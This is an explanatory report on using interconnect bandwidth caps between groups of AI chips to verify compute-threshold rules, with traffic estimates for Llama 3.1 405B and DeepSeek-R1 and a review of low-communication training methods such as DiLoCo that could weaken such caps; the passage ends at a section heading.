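# Interconnect bandwidth limits as a way to detect and prevent large-scale AI training

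## What a bandwidth limit is meant to show

An interconnect bandwidth limit is a cap on how much data per second can pass between groups of computer chips in a data centre. AI governance researchers have proposed such caps to check that the owner of a data centre is not using it to train a large AI model. Training a large model on thousands of chips normally involves running many copies of it and keeping them in step, which requires a great deal of communication between chips. When a company serves a finished model to customers, each copy can work alone. So if a regulator slows the links between groups of chips but leaves the links inside each group fast, the company should still be able to serve its model, while training a large one should become impractically slow.

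### Training and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Training adjusts those parameters in repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its prediction of each next token with the actual token. They then work backwards through the model's layers to calculate how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. The result is the gradient, a list of corrections with one entry per parameter. The training software applies these corrections before the next step begins.

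The usual measure of a training run is its total arithmetic, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which for Llama 3.1 405B gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* to estimate how many accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic) such a run needs. Finishing in 60 days takes about 18,500 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

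Those chips have to communicate partly because the model does not fit on one of them. During training, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes of memory, including its correction and other bookkeeping, so Xu and colleagues estimate that holding this model takes at least 102 H100s. Meta split each layer across eight chips and divided the stack of layers into 16 successive stages, which is called pipeline parallelism, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips.

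But 128 chips alone would need nearly 24 years for the job. Developers shorten this with data parallelism, which means training many copies of the model at once on different text. After each step, the copies combine their gradients so that all of them apply the same corrections. The 18,500-chip estimate implies about 145 copies. A single gradient for this model, at two bytes per entry, takes up 810 GB.

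Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs. The parameters stay fixed, so there is no gradient to share. Memory needs also fall, to about two bytes per parameter plus working space, and Meta serves the same model on 16 H100s. The chips within one copy still exchange intermediate results for every token, and the model becomes unusable if the links between them are slow. But separate copies answer separate requests, so they don't need to exchange data with each other. The traffic in and out of a copy is mainly questions and answers, typically a few kilobytes of text each.

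### Nodes, pods and clusters

Manufacturers typically mount two to eight accelerators in a server, called a node, and operators connect many nodes into a cluster. Links between nodes are slower than links within them. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on inference systems, describes a standard Nvidia layout in which NVLink, the company's short-range connection, joins eight accelerators inside a node, and each accelerator has its own 400 Gbit/s network card for reaching other nodes.

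Network engineers measure bandwidth in bits per second, while chip designers mostly use bytes per second. One byte is eight bits, so 400 Gbit/s is 50 GB/s. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives 900 GB/s for the H100's NVLink connections, counting both directions together. Bandwidth in each direction is therefore 450 GB/s inside the node and 50 GB/s outside it, a factor of nine. Confusing bits with bytes causes an error of a factor of eight, which is a risk when a proposed limit is given without units.

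The fast inner group used to be confined to a single server, but it can now extend well beyond one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a rack in which nine NVLink switches connect 72 chips of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, and Xu and colleagues report that Google's own accelerator network can link 9,216 chips. Proposals for bandwidth limits therefore use the term "pod" for a group of accelerators with fast links among themselves that the limit treats as one unit, whether that is a node, a rack or several racks. An inter-pod limit caps the traffic into and out of each pod.

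A pod also has more than one connection to the outside. In the layout *DualPath* describes, every node has a second network card for storage, with a bandwidth of up to 400 Gbit/s. Data centres also have a front-end network for the internet. An inter-pod limit that covered only the main network between chips would leave these routes open.

### A total that outsiders cannot see

Several rules and proposals set thresholds for the total computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that same threshold to the federal government (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms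 for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a much stricter treaty that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP.

The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Under the assumptions that gave 18,500 chips for that model, a 60-day run would need roughly 490 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP, 4,900 to reach 10^25 and 49,000 to reach 10^26.

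Computing power attracts regulators because it depends on physical chips, which come from a handful of firms and sit in buildings where an inspector can count them, while data and algorithms can be copied. The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board named computing power in a brief as one of the most promising places to verify what AI developers do (United Nations, 2025). Lawfare makes a similar case and lists a chip's bandwidth with other chips among the properties that make computing power easy to measure.

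Counting chips does not show what they were used for, however. The same accelerators can serve customers, run small experiments and train a large model at different times. The developer's logs record these uses, but the developer writes those logs, so a verifier (the party doing the checking) cannot rely on them alone. The verifier could re-run part of a declared job to see whether the result matches, but would need the developer's code, data and weights (the trained parameters), and a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which discusses verification between rival states, calls the need for such a data centre "a tall order".

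Demand for a less intrusive check has grown in 2026. In July, employees of frontier AI companies wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported. A company or country that fears its rivals is unlikely to slow down if it has only their promise to do the same.

Bandwidth is attractive because an inspector can measure or restrict it without reading the traffic, which can stay encrypted. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, contrast this with network taps, which typically copy the contents of the traffic for a verifier to analyse. They concede that traffic volumes and rates might reveal something about the models in use, but they think this risk is easy to reduce.

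A bandwidth limit enforces a compute threshold only indirectly, because it restricts how many chips can work efficiently on one model rather than counting operations. The number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time available, gives a ceiling on the size of a training run. Scher and Thiergart use the example of a pod of 128 chips. If the limit stops that pod from training a model jointly with any other, 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed need about 230 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, more than six years to reach 10^25 and more than sixty to reach 10^26. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast, which cuts the first figure to about 100 days and the second to under three years. A 128-chip pod would therefore make it impractical to breach the Californian threshold, but would do little to enforce the treaty draft, at least without a smaller pod or some further check.

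Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a pre-training run (the first and usually largest phase of training) is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Bandwidth is a proxy for compute, so it is an even less direct measure of risk. Regulators often use rough measures, so this doesn't rule out a bandwidth limit, but even a perfectly enforced limit would have the same flaws as the compute threshold it is based on.

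### Capping, monitoring and deciding what a rule covers

Proposals put link speed to three different uses, and evidence that supports one of them does not automatically support the others.

The most forceful use of a bandwidth limit is a hard cap. A regulator or treaty body has the data centre's network built or altered so that pods can exchange data only very slowly. Scher and Thiergart aim to make large training runs take, for instance, 100 times longer than they would on the same chips with fast links. The verifier has to know that the cap is in place, that it covers every route out of the pod and that nobody has tampered with it, but does not have to recognise training when it happens. If those conditions hold, they support the claim that the chips could not have trained a large model together in any useful time. The cap also slows down legitimate jobs that need fast links across pods.

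Monitoring measures network traffic without restricting it. The prover, the party that has to show it is following the rule, reports traffic between nodes or pods, and the verifier looks for readings above an agreed level. This disrupts normal work less than a strict cap does. Loading a model onto the chips causes a short burst of traffic that a cap would slow down, but that a person reviewing the data can excuse. However, an alert doesn't stop a violation, so somebody has to respond to it, and it is only useful if the readings are genuine. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a monitor purely in software and described it as "trivially spoofable", since the prover's own machines produced every number. That may be good enough for a company that wants to volunteer some transparency, but it is not good enough between hostile states.

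The third use is to help lawmakers decide, before any inspection, which hardware a rule should cover. Shavit observed that the chips in large training runs differ from consumer chips mainly in how fast they communicate with one another, so a rule could cover fast-linked chips and spare people who own a gaming computer. US export rules have used link speed in this way. Mistakes in the definition are more serious than they look, because hardware that falls outside it gets no scrutiny. Shavit warned in 2023 that large-scale training on slowly linked consumer chips might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to 2026 work by Rahman on whether regulators can safely exempt chips that have only internet-grade connections.

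### From the fixed set to a prototype

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, introduced this kind of bandwidth limit in January 2024 under the name "fixed set", meaning a small group of chips that communicate fast with one another and only very slowly with anything else. They proposed it for export control, where the concern is that a buyer could acquire chips for a harmless purpose and then assemble them into a supercomputer.

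In November of that year, Scher and Thiergart applied the idea to arms control. They asked how governments could verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, assuming that a well-resourced state would be trying to cheat. Among the methods that classify what chips are doing from the outside, they called bandwidth limits "especially promising" because a limit probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the hardware and monitoring of it, and no access to code. They also recognized early that the main danger was developers learning to train with much less communication.

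O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, added a more flexible variant. Instead of permanently fixing the group of chips, an authority could set an adjustable cap on the number of chips that may connect, or on the total bandwidth between them, and raise the cap for an operator with permission to do more.

The idea existed only on paper until people began to build it, and in July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a prototype. They ran both training and inference on a cluster of four chips in two nodes and monitored the traffic between them. They judged the basic mechanism straightforward to implement and called for more research, but listed many ways their set-up differed from a real data centre. The people behind these papers overlap a good deal (Scher supervised the prototype, and Kulp is one of the lead authors of the 2025 report), so their agreement is weaker evidence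 than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. The papers also leave the right bandwidth limit unsettled. O'Gara and colleagues listed the pod size and bandwidth cap as open questions, and a year later Sarbakysh and Moskvin still chose their threshold mainly from their own test runs and what they called "rough visual cues" in the graphs.

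## How much data training and inference send between chips

To set a bandwidth limit, a regulator needs to estimate how much data a pod exchanges with other pods while training a large model and while serving one. Meta published enough detail about Llama 3.1 405B to work out both amounts.

### One step of training

For much of Llama 3's training run, Meta used 16,384 H100s to run 128 copies of the model, with each copy spread across 128 chips (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). In each step, every copy processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, or 131,072 tokens, for a total of about 16.8 million tokens across the cluster.

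A step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run the text through the model and store many of the intermediate results. This takes about two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass uses those results to calculate the corrections and takes about four, so together the passes give the rule of six. Up to this point, the 128 copies do not need to exchange data.

Each copy now has a gradient based on its own 131,072 tokens, but the update should reflect all 16.8 million. So the copies add their gradients together, entry by entry, and every copy receives the total, an operation that network engineers call an all-reduce. Without it they would drift apart into 128 different models, each trained on a small share of the data. (Some newer methods tolerate a certain amount of drift in order to save communication.)

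In the simplest all-reduce, each worker (here, one copy of the model on its 128 chips) sends its gradient to a central machine and gets back the total, which is the same size as one gradient. With 128 workers, the central machine has to receive 128 gradients and send 128 totals in every step, so developers usually spread the adding among the workers instead.

One common way to add up the workers' gradients is to pass them around a ring. Suppose there are four workers, and each cuts its gradient into four pieces. In each of the first three rounds, every worker sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that piece. Each worker then holds one piece of the finished total. In three more rounds, they pass the finished pieces around until every worker has all four. Each worker has sent six quarter-size pieces, or 1.5 times the size of the gradient.

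With N workers, each worker sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the gradient size, or 1.98 times for Meta's 128 copies. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that workers cannot send and receive less than this if they do all the adding themselves. Switches that add the numbers in transit can roughly halve the amount, to one gradient in each direction. The lower figure is safer for a regulator to use, since a developer trying to evade a limit would pick the method that sends the least data.

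### Splitting one copy across chips

The copies of the model exchange gradients once per step, but the chips within a copy have to communicate much more often. They mostly send activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, each token's activations passed between layers consist of 16,384 numbers.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. A layer consists mainly of matrices, large grids of parameters that the chips multiply by the activations. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every matrix, each chip computes only part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before continuing. They do this after every one or two multiplications, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain-language companion to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper. Developers therefore use tensor parallelism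 only over fast, short-range links such as NVLink.

Tensor parallelism also sends a large volume of data. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and Meta trained it with eight-way tensor parallelism. At the training speed Meta reported, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives roughly 19 GB/s for each chip, about nine times that chip's share of a ring all-reduce with 16-bit gradients. This is probably an underestimate, because their simplified model merges two exchanges that an ordinary layer makes separately. A 50 GB/s network card could carry that average, but the chips cannot start the next multiplication until they have combined their results, so slower links would leave them idle thousands of times in every step.

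Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them each token will use. The experts sit on different chips, so a token's activations must travel to the chosen expert and the results must return before the next layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that this traffic is modest if each token goes to a single expert. If a token uses several experts, the chips must also combine the outputs, which requires more communication.

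In pipeline parallelism, activations travel only from one stage to the next. In the backward pass, a list of corrections of the same size travels the other way. This is much less data than tensor parallelism produces, but later stages sit idle until the earlier ones have finished. Developers reduce the idle time by feeding the text through in small portions called microbatches. With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the simplest schedule still leaves chips idle 48% of the time. Giving each chip several separate runs of layers reduces the idle time further, but it increases traffic because data must cross between stages more often.

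Meta arranged these methods according to how much bandwidth they need and how well they tolerate delay. It kept tensor parallelism inside the eight-chip server, ran the 16-stage pipeline between servers and used data parallelism across the longest distances. Data parallelism can tolerate those distances because its exchanges partly overlap with the arithmetic, as chips can send corrections for one layer while still working on another. For a later phase with very long texts, Meta also divided each text among 16 groups of chips, a method called context parallelism.

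A regulator can conveniently restrict only the gradient exchange of a model like Llama by limiting bandwidth around a 128-chip pod, because the model's tensor and pipeline traffic stays inside the pod.

### The Llama 3.1 405B calculation

Scher and Thiergart used Meta's figures to estimate the gap. Their 128-chip pod holds exactly one copy of the model during training.

They assume 16-bit entries, so the gradient takes up 810 GB (they give 812 GB, a small error that doesn't affect the result). Processing the 131,072 tokens in a step takes 131,072 × 6 × 405 billion, or about 3.2 × 10^17 operations. Meta reported 400 trillion operations per second per chip, so 128 chips perform about 5.1 × 10^16 per second and finish the step in 6.2 seconds. Sending 810 GB every 6.2 seconds requires an average of 131 GB/s in each direction.

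The length of the whole run provides a check on the step time. At 16.8 million tokens per step, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 930,000 steps, or 67 days at that step time. Scher and Thiergart round the batch down to 16 million tokens and get 70 days, which they compare with a reported duration of about 60 days. These estimates needn't match the reported duration exactly, because Meta changed the batch size and other settings during the run.

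For inference, only text has to cross the boundary. The model's vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them (2^17 is 131,072). Meta measured a throughput of about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 H100s when the model was reading prompts. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 chips would process 40,000 tokens per second, which is 680,000 bits per second, or 85 KB/s. Generating text is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on the same 16 chips, or 17 KB/s for a pod. Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure to be conservative. The ratio of 131 GB/s to 85 KB/s is about 1.5 million.

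Some assumptions make the gap look smaller than it was in practice. Meta summed its gradients in 32-bit numbers, which doubles the volume. A ring all-reduce nearly doubles it again, to more than 500 GB/s. Text also compresses well, and Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is likely achievable.

The inference throughput is the least certain input, because Scher and Thiergart extrapolated it from two servers to a pod eight times as large, and chips in a larger pod may each process more tokens. The amount of arithmetic required roughly limits how large the error can be. Inference needs only the forward pass, which is a third of the work of training. If the chips ran as efficiently as they did in training, the pod would read about 63,000 tokens per second and receive 134 KB/s, for a ratio of just under one million. Even at the chips' theoretical peak speed, which no real workload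 reaches, the ratio would be about 400,000. Simpler number formats can raise the peak, and Meta found that 8-bit arithmetic improved prompt reading by up to 50%, but a gain of that size would still leave a very large gap.

The ratio is more sensitive to the number of tokens each pod processes between exchanges. The gradient is the same size however many tokens went into it, so a pod that processes more tokens before each exchange needs less bandwidth. If a developer kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens but used only eight pods, each pod would need only 8 GB/s, about 95,000 times the inference traffic. Each step would take about 100 seconds, though, and the run would last almost three years.

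A developer could instead keep all 128 pods and make the batch larger. This helps until the batch reaches the critical batch size, beyond which extra text in each step adds little to the accuracy of the correction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the critical size to increase as models improve, and Meta did raise its batch from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million as training progressed. How much further developers can increase the batch is unknown, and it affects how much traffic ordinary training needs.

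### Sending activations between pods instead

A developer facing an inter-pod limit could also use pipeline parallelism, giving each pod a run of successive layers. The pods would then send each other activations instead of full gradients. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, pipeline parallelism had the advantage in smaller clusters when network bandwidth was the bottleneck, because it needs the least communication for each additional split.

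For Llama 3.1 405B, one token's activations take up 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 33 KB, and the gradients sent backwards take up the same amount. The same token takes 17 bits as text, so pipeline training sends about 31,000 times as much data per token as inference. Scher and Thiergart give a more cautious estimate, saying that the difference appears to be "at least 1,000x".

The traffic per second depends on how many tokens pass through each pod per second, which depends on how much of the model each pod holds. Scher and Thiergart imagine 128 pods in a single chain training a model 128 times as deep as Llama. Each pod would do as much arithmetic per token as before and handle about 21,000 tokens per second. With Llama's activation size, it would send about 0.7 GB/s forwards and 0.7 GB/s backwards. The total of 1.4 GB/s is about 16,000 times the inference traffic and about a hundredth of the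 gradient exchange.

But a model that deep would have around 52 trillion parameters. To train Llama itself, the developer might form eight chains of 16 pods, with each pod holding a sixteenth of the layers. Tokens would pass through 16 times as fast, so each pod would send about 22 GB/s of activations and corrections. Each pod would also exchange gradients for its own layers with the matching pods in the other seven chains, adding about 8 GB/s. The total of 30 GB/s is still almost a quarter of the original figure.

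| Traffic across the edge of a 128-chip pod | Average rate each way | Multiple of prompt reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, ring all-reduce | 260 GB/s | 3 million |
| Gradients, minimum | 131 GB/s | 1.5 million |
| Llama split over 16 pods, eight chains | 30 GB/s | 350,000 |
| Model 128 times as deep, one chain | 1.4 GB/s | 16,000 |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 KB/s | 1 |
| Inference, generating text | 17 KB/s | 0.2 |

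All the training rates in the table assume 16-bit numbers and no compression. A developer could also design a model to stay under the limit. Scher and Thiergart consider one with only 5,000 activations per token, which would cut the traffic in the single chain to about 0.4 GB/s, or 5,000 times that of inference. They also point out that activations grow more slowly than the total parameter count, so pipeline traffic becomes relatively smaller as models get larger. A regulator who derived a limit only from gradient traffic could therefore set it far too high.

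### A second estimate, for DeepSeek-R1

Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a similar comparison in 2026 for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits per entry, its gradient is 1.342 TB. If a step lasts 10 seconds, each node has to send and receive about 134 GB/s, which they round to 10^11 bytes per second.

For inference, the paper assumes a node of 72 chips and a throughput of 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which it describes as the upper end of what the research firm SemiAnalysis measured. At two bytes per token, the node's traffic is 1.4 MB/s, or about 10^6 bytes per second. The ratio is therefore around 100,000, about one-fifteenth of the ratio for Llama.

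Almost all the difference comes from inference, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin's chips process more than 30 times as many tokens per second as Meta's did. Their hardware and software are newer, and DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. The training rates are nearly the same, but this is partly luck, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not measure the 10-second step and chose it as a reasonable round number.

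So the gap can shrink as inference becomes more efficient. But the same improvements would also speed up training, and pods would have to exchange gradients more often if the batch stayed the same size. The DeepSeek-R1 estimate doesn't account for this because it fixes the step at 10 seconds, so it may understate the gap on the newest hardware. Neither estimate is precise enough to set a limit, but even if either were off by a factor of ten, full gradient exchange would still need far more bandwidth than text inference.

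### Why developers pay for fast links

Meta gave each H100 a 400 Gbit/s connection, so a group of 128 chips could in principle send 6,400 GB/s. The 131 GB/s for gradients is about 2% of that.

The average rate doesn't reflect when the data is sent. Much of the exchange comes late in the step, because the chips can't finish adding up the corrections for a layer until the last passage of text has gone back through it. At 6,400 GB/s, sending 810 GB takes about an eighth of a second. At 131 GB/s, it takes as long as the arithmetic, and thousands of expensive chips sit idle during any part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with the arithmetic. Over an ordinary 1 Gbit/s office connection, a single exchange would take 1.8 hours.

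Adding chips makes the problem worse. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the total batch the same, so each copy of the model received half as much text per step and had to exchange gradients almost twice as often. The chips went from achieving 43% of their peak speed to 41%, a drop Meta attributes to the smaller batch per copy.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run can get before such losses become serious, which they defined as efficiency falling below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. They built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month training run across a given number of chips. For H100 servers joined by standard InfiniBand links, the threshold was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for models that use all their parameters on every token. It was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10^28, because Nvidia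 had roughly tripled the arithmetic speed of its servers between the two generations but only doubled their network bandwidth. In a hypothetical cluster where every H100 could reach every other at NVLink speed, the H100 threshold rose twentyfold, to 4 × 10^29.

Above a certain size, training runs are limited by latency, the minimum time each message takes to arrive, and more bandwidth no longer helps. A model's layers have to run one after another, so the delays add up. Epoch AI assumes that each multiplication and the communication after it take nine microseconds. At that rate, a model with 120 layers needs at least 4 milliseconds per training step, however many chips work on it. Since larger models need more steps, a three-month run can't exceed about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

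These are theoretical results from 2024, and they depend heavily on assumptions about batch size. According to Epoch AI, a more optimistic estimate of how batches can grow raises the first threshold from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Even the lower number is 200 times California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The natural bottlenecks of a well-built data centre therefore don't prevent the training runs that regulators currently want to know about, and a limit would have to make the network far slower than any developer would choose.

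Developers are building faster networks for large-scale training. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes network interfaces of 800 Gbit/s, twice as fast as those in Meta's Llama cluster, and a design that connects about 131,000 chips through only two layers of switches. OpenAI uses the system in its largest clusters of Nvidia GB200 chips, including its site in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI says that a single training step can involve many millions of transfers, and that one late transfer can leave chips idle across the whole job.

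In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, the technical paper on the same system, Araujo, Chow and colleagues report data from a pre-training job on 75,000 chips. They aim to overlap as much communication as possible with computation, so that chips spend less time waiting for data. They also design for "full bisection bandwidth", meaning that either half of the cluster can send data to the other half at full speed, because this lets operators place a job on almost any set of chips. Such a network has no slow boundary that a regulator could simply adopt as the edge of a pod.

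In Meta's earlier network, every chip within a group of 3,072 could communicate at full speed, but the links between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all chips to do so at once. Meta's engineers arranged the Llama run to keep traffic across those links low. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that Meta raised the capacity to about 36% of that needed in its newer clusters of more than 100,000 chips, to support training at larger scale. Such a cluster can fill several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes how Meta joins the buildings into a single high-performance network that it can extend one building at a time.

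The groups of chips joined by fast links are also getting larger. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Huawei accelerators in one tightly linked unit. According to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), Huawei designed it largely for serving big models, especially those that spread their experts over many chips, but the same hardware is attractive for training. A regulator who drew the pod boundary around such a unit to protect inference would leave 384 chips free to train together, three times as many as in Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip example.

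## Training methods that need less communication

The 131 GB/s figure for Llama 3.1 405B assumes that every copy of the model shares a complete gradient after every step. Machine-learning researchers have tried for several years to avoid that exchange, mostly for reasons unrelated to regulation. Housing and powering tens of thousands of chips on one site is expensive, and when all of them must synchronize after every step, one broken chip can stop the rest. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately for long stretches and then exchange smaller updates. This also reduces the traffic used to distinguish training from inference under a bandwidth limit.

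### DiLoCo step by step

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng et al., 2023), short for "distributed low-communication" training, introduced the method on which most of the later work builds. The method divides the chips into groups called workers, with fast links within each group and slow links between groups. In a data centre with an inter-pod limit, each worker would be a pod.

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round, every worker has an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text. Each worker trains its copy alone for H steps, using ordinary methods within the group, and the copies drift apart because they are trained on different text. Each worker then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result has one entry per parameter, like a gradient, but it combines the changes from H steps instead of one. The workers average these differences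 and use the average to update the shared starting point for the next round.

The simplest update replaces each parameter with the mean of the workers' values. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly and got better results with momentum, which adds part of the earlier rounds' updates to each new one. This strengthens changes that recur from round to round and weakens those that cancel out.

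The main DiLoCo experiment used eight workers, a model of 150 million parameters and H = 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Conventional data-parallel training, with a gradient exchange at every step, reached 15.30 on the same amount of text. This comparison slightly favors DiLoCo, because the conventional run used batches eight times the normal size. A conventional run with normal batches and eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore did as well as conventional training with large batches, but learned less from the same amount of text than the slower run did.

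### A formula for the traffic

The average rate at which each worker sends data is

B = (P × b) / (C × H × t)

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter before compression, C the compression factor, H the number of steps between exchanges and t the time per step in seconds.

For Llama 3.1 405B on 128-chip pods, P × b is 810 GB and t is 6.2 seconds. With C = 1 and H = 1, the formula gives the earlier figure of 131 GB/s. If the pods exchange updates every 100 steps and compress them 100-fold, the rate falls by a factor of 10,000 to about 13 MB/s, roughly a tenth of the capacity of a 1 Gbit/s office connection.

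The size of the model matters less than the formula suggests. If the model uses all its parameters on every token, the time per step is 6 × P × T / F, where T is the number of tokens a pod processes per step and F is the pod's speed in operations per second. Substituting this for t cancels P:

B = (b × F) / (6 × T × C × H)

A model twice as large sends updates twice as big, but each step takes twice as long, so the average rate stays the same. But a pod of faster chips needs more bandwidth. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, so using it would raise the 13 MB/s to nearly 30 MB/s, unless the developer also made the batches larger.

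The formula gives only the traffic. It would take experiments to show whether a model trained with H = 100 and 100-fold compression would be any good.

### Spreading the exchange over time

Plain DiLoCo reduces the average traffic but still sends everything at once at the end of a round. In the Llama example, a round of 100 steps lasts about ten minutes. If the link's bandwidth only matched the average traffic rate, the pods would train for ten minutes and then wait ten minutes for the exchange, doubling the length of the run.

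Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to deal with this. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanged them in turn, so the traffic no longer came in one burst. They let workers continue training while a fragment was in transit, and blended the averaged version into the local copy when it arrived. They also cut each number in the update to four bits.

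Delaying updates by up to ten steps worsened a 500-million-parameter model's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) by less than 0.2%. This matters for a bandwidth cap because a developer whose chips never wait for the network can use a slow link continuously.

In their largest test of the full method, the team trained a model of one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens with two workers and H = 100. The loss was 2.45, the same as with conventional data parallelism. The workers exchanged 11 terabytes in total, about 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes exchanged with the conventional method. The formula gives the same factor for H = 100 and a fourfold compression from 16 bits to 4. The team estimated that over a 1 Gbit/s link, the conventional run would have taken 1,097 hours and the streaming run under nine. With unlimited bandwidth, either would have taken about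 seven hours.

The team also simulated training larger models. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, conventional training needed 100 Gbit/s between workers for a model of one billion parameters and 300 Gbit/s for one of 100 billion. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s at every size. The simulation covered only the speed of training, not how good a 100-billion-parameter model would be.

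All the workers still had to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Each worker sends its fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The synchroniser waits briefly, combines the fragments from whichever workers are ready, giving more weight to workers that have processed more text, and sends back an updated fragment. A worker that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

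The team's main aim was to cope with hardware failures. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue on fewer chips after a failure. With eight decoupled workers, the share rose to 88%. The method also used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training. In a comparison without failures, a five-billion-parameter model trained with the method on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training.

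Google DeepMind (2026) has also used the method outside simulations, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. These links are about 20 to 50 times as fast as the 13 MB/s in the Llama example, so the run is not evidence that the method works at the lowest bandwidths. But it shows that a leading developer has commercial reasons to keep improving these methods, whatever regulators do.

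### How compression works

Developers can shrink an update by using fewer bits for each number or by sending fewer numbers. In the 2025 Streaming DiLoCo experiments, using four-bit numbers did not measurably worsen the model, but sending fewer numbers, by setting part of the update to zero, made it significantly worse.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) presents *SparseLoCo*, which gets around this problem with error feedback. Each worker keeps a record of everything it left out of its last update. Before compressing the next update, it adds that record, slightly reduced, to the new changes. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction therefore add up until the worker sends them.

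*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact settings for the largest model trained this way. The software cuts the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 largest in each. It stores each of these in two bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block (2^12 is 4,096). A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. At 32 bits per number it would take 131,072, so the compression factor is 146. Measured against the 16-bit numbers in the Llama calculation, the factor is 73, so anyone using the formula needs to know how many bits per number a published figure assumes before compression.

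In theory, a more efficient encoding could record the positions in about 7.4 bits each, which would raise the factor from 146 to roughly 220. Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to that limit took too much extra processing.

The formula also doesn't account for incoming traffic, which can be much larger than outgoing traffic when updates are sparse. Workers that exchange full gradients can add them together in transit, so each receives about as much as it sends. Two sparse updates usually keep different entries, so their sum is less sparse than either. In SparseLoCo, every worker therefore downloads every other worker's update separately. With 128 pods each sending 13 MB/s, each pod would receive about 1.7 GB/s. A central synchroniser could instead return a single combined update, but the combined update would be much harder to compress. A cap on both incoming and outgoing traffic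 would therefore restrict this design far more than one would expect from the 13 MB/s that each pod sends.

### From 150 million parameters to 72 billion

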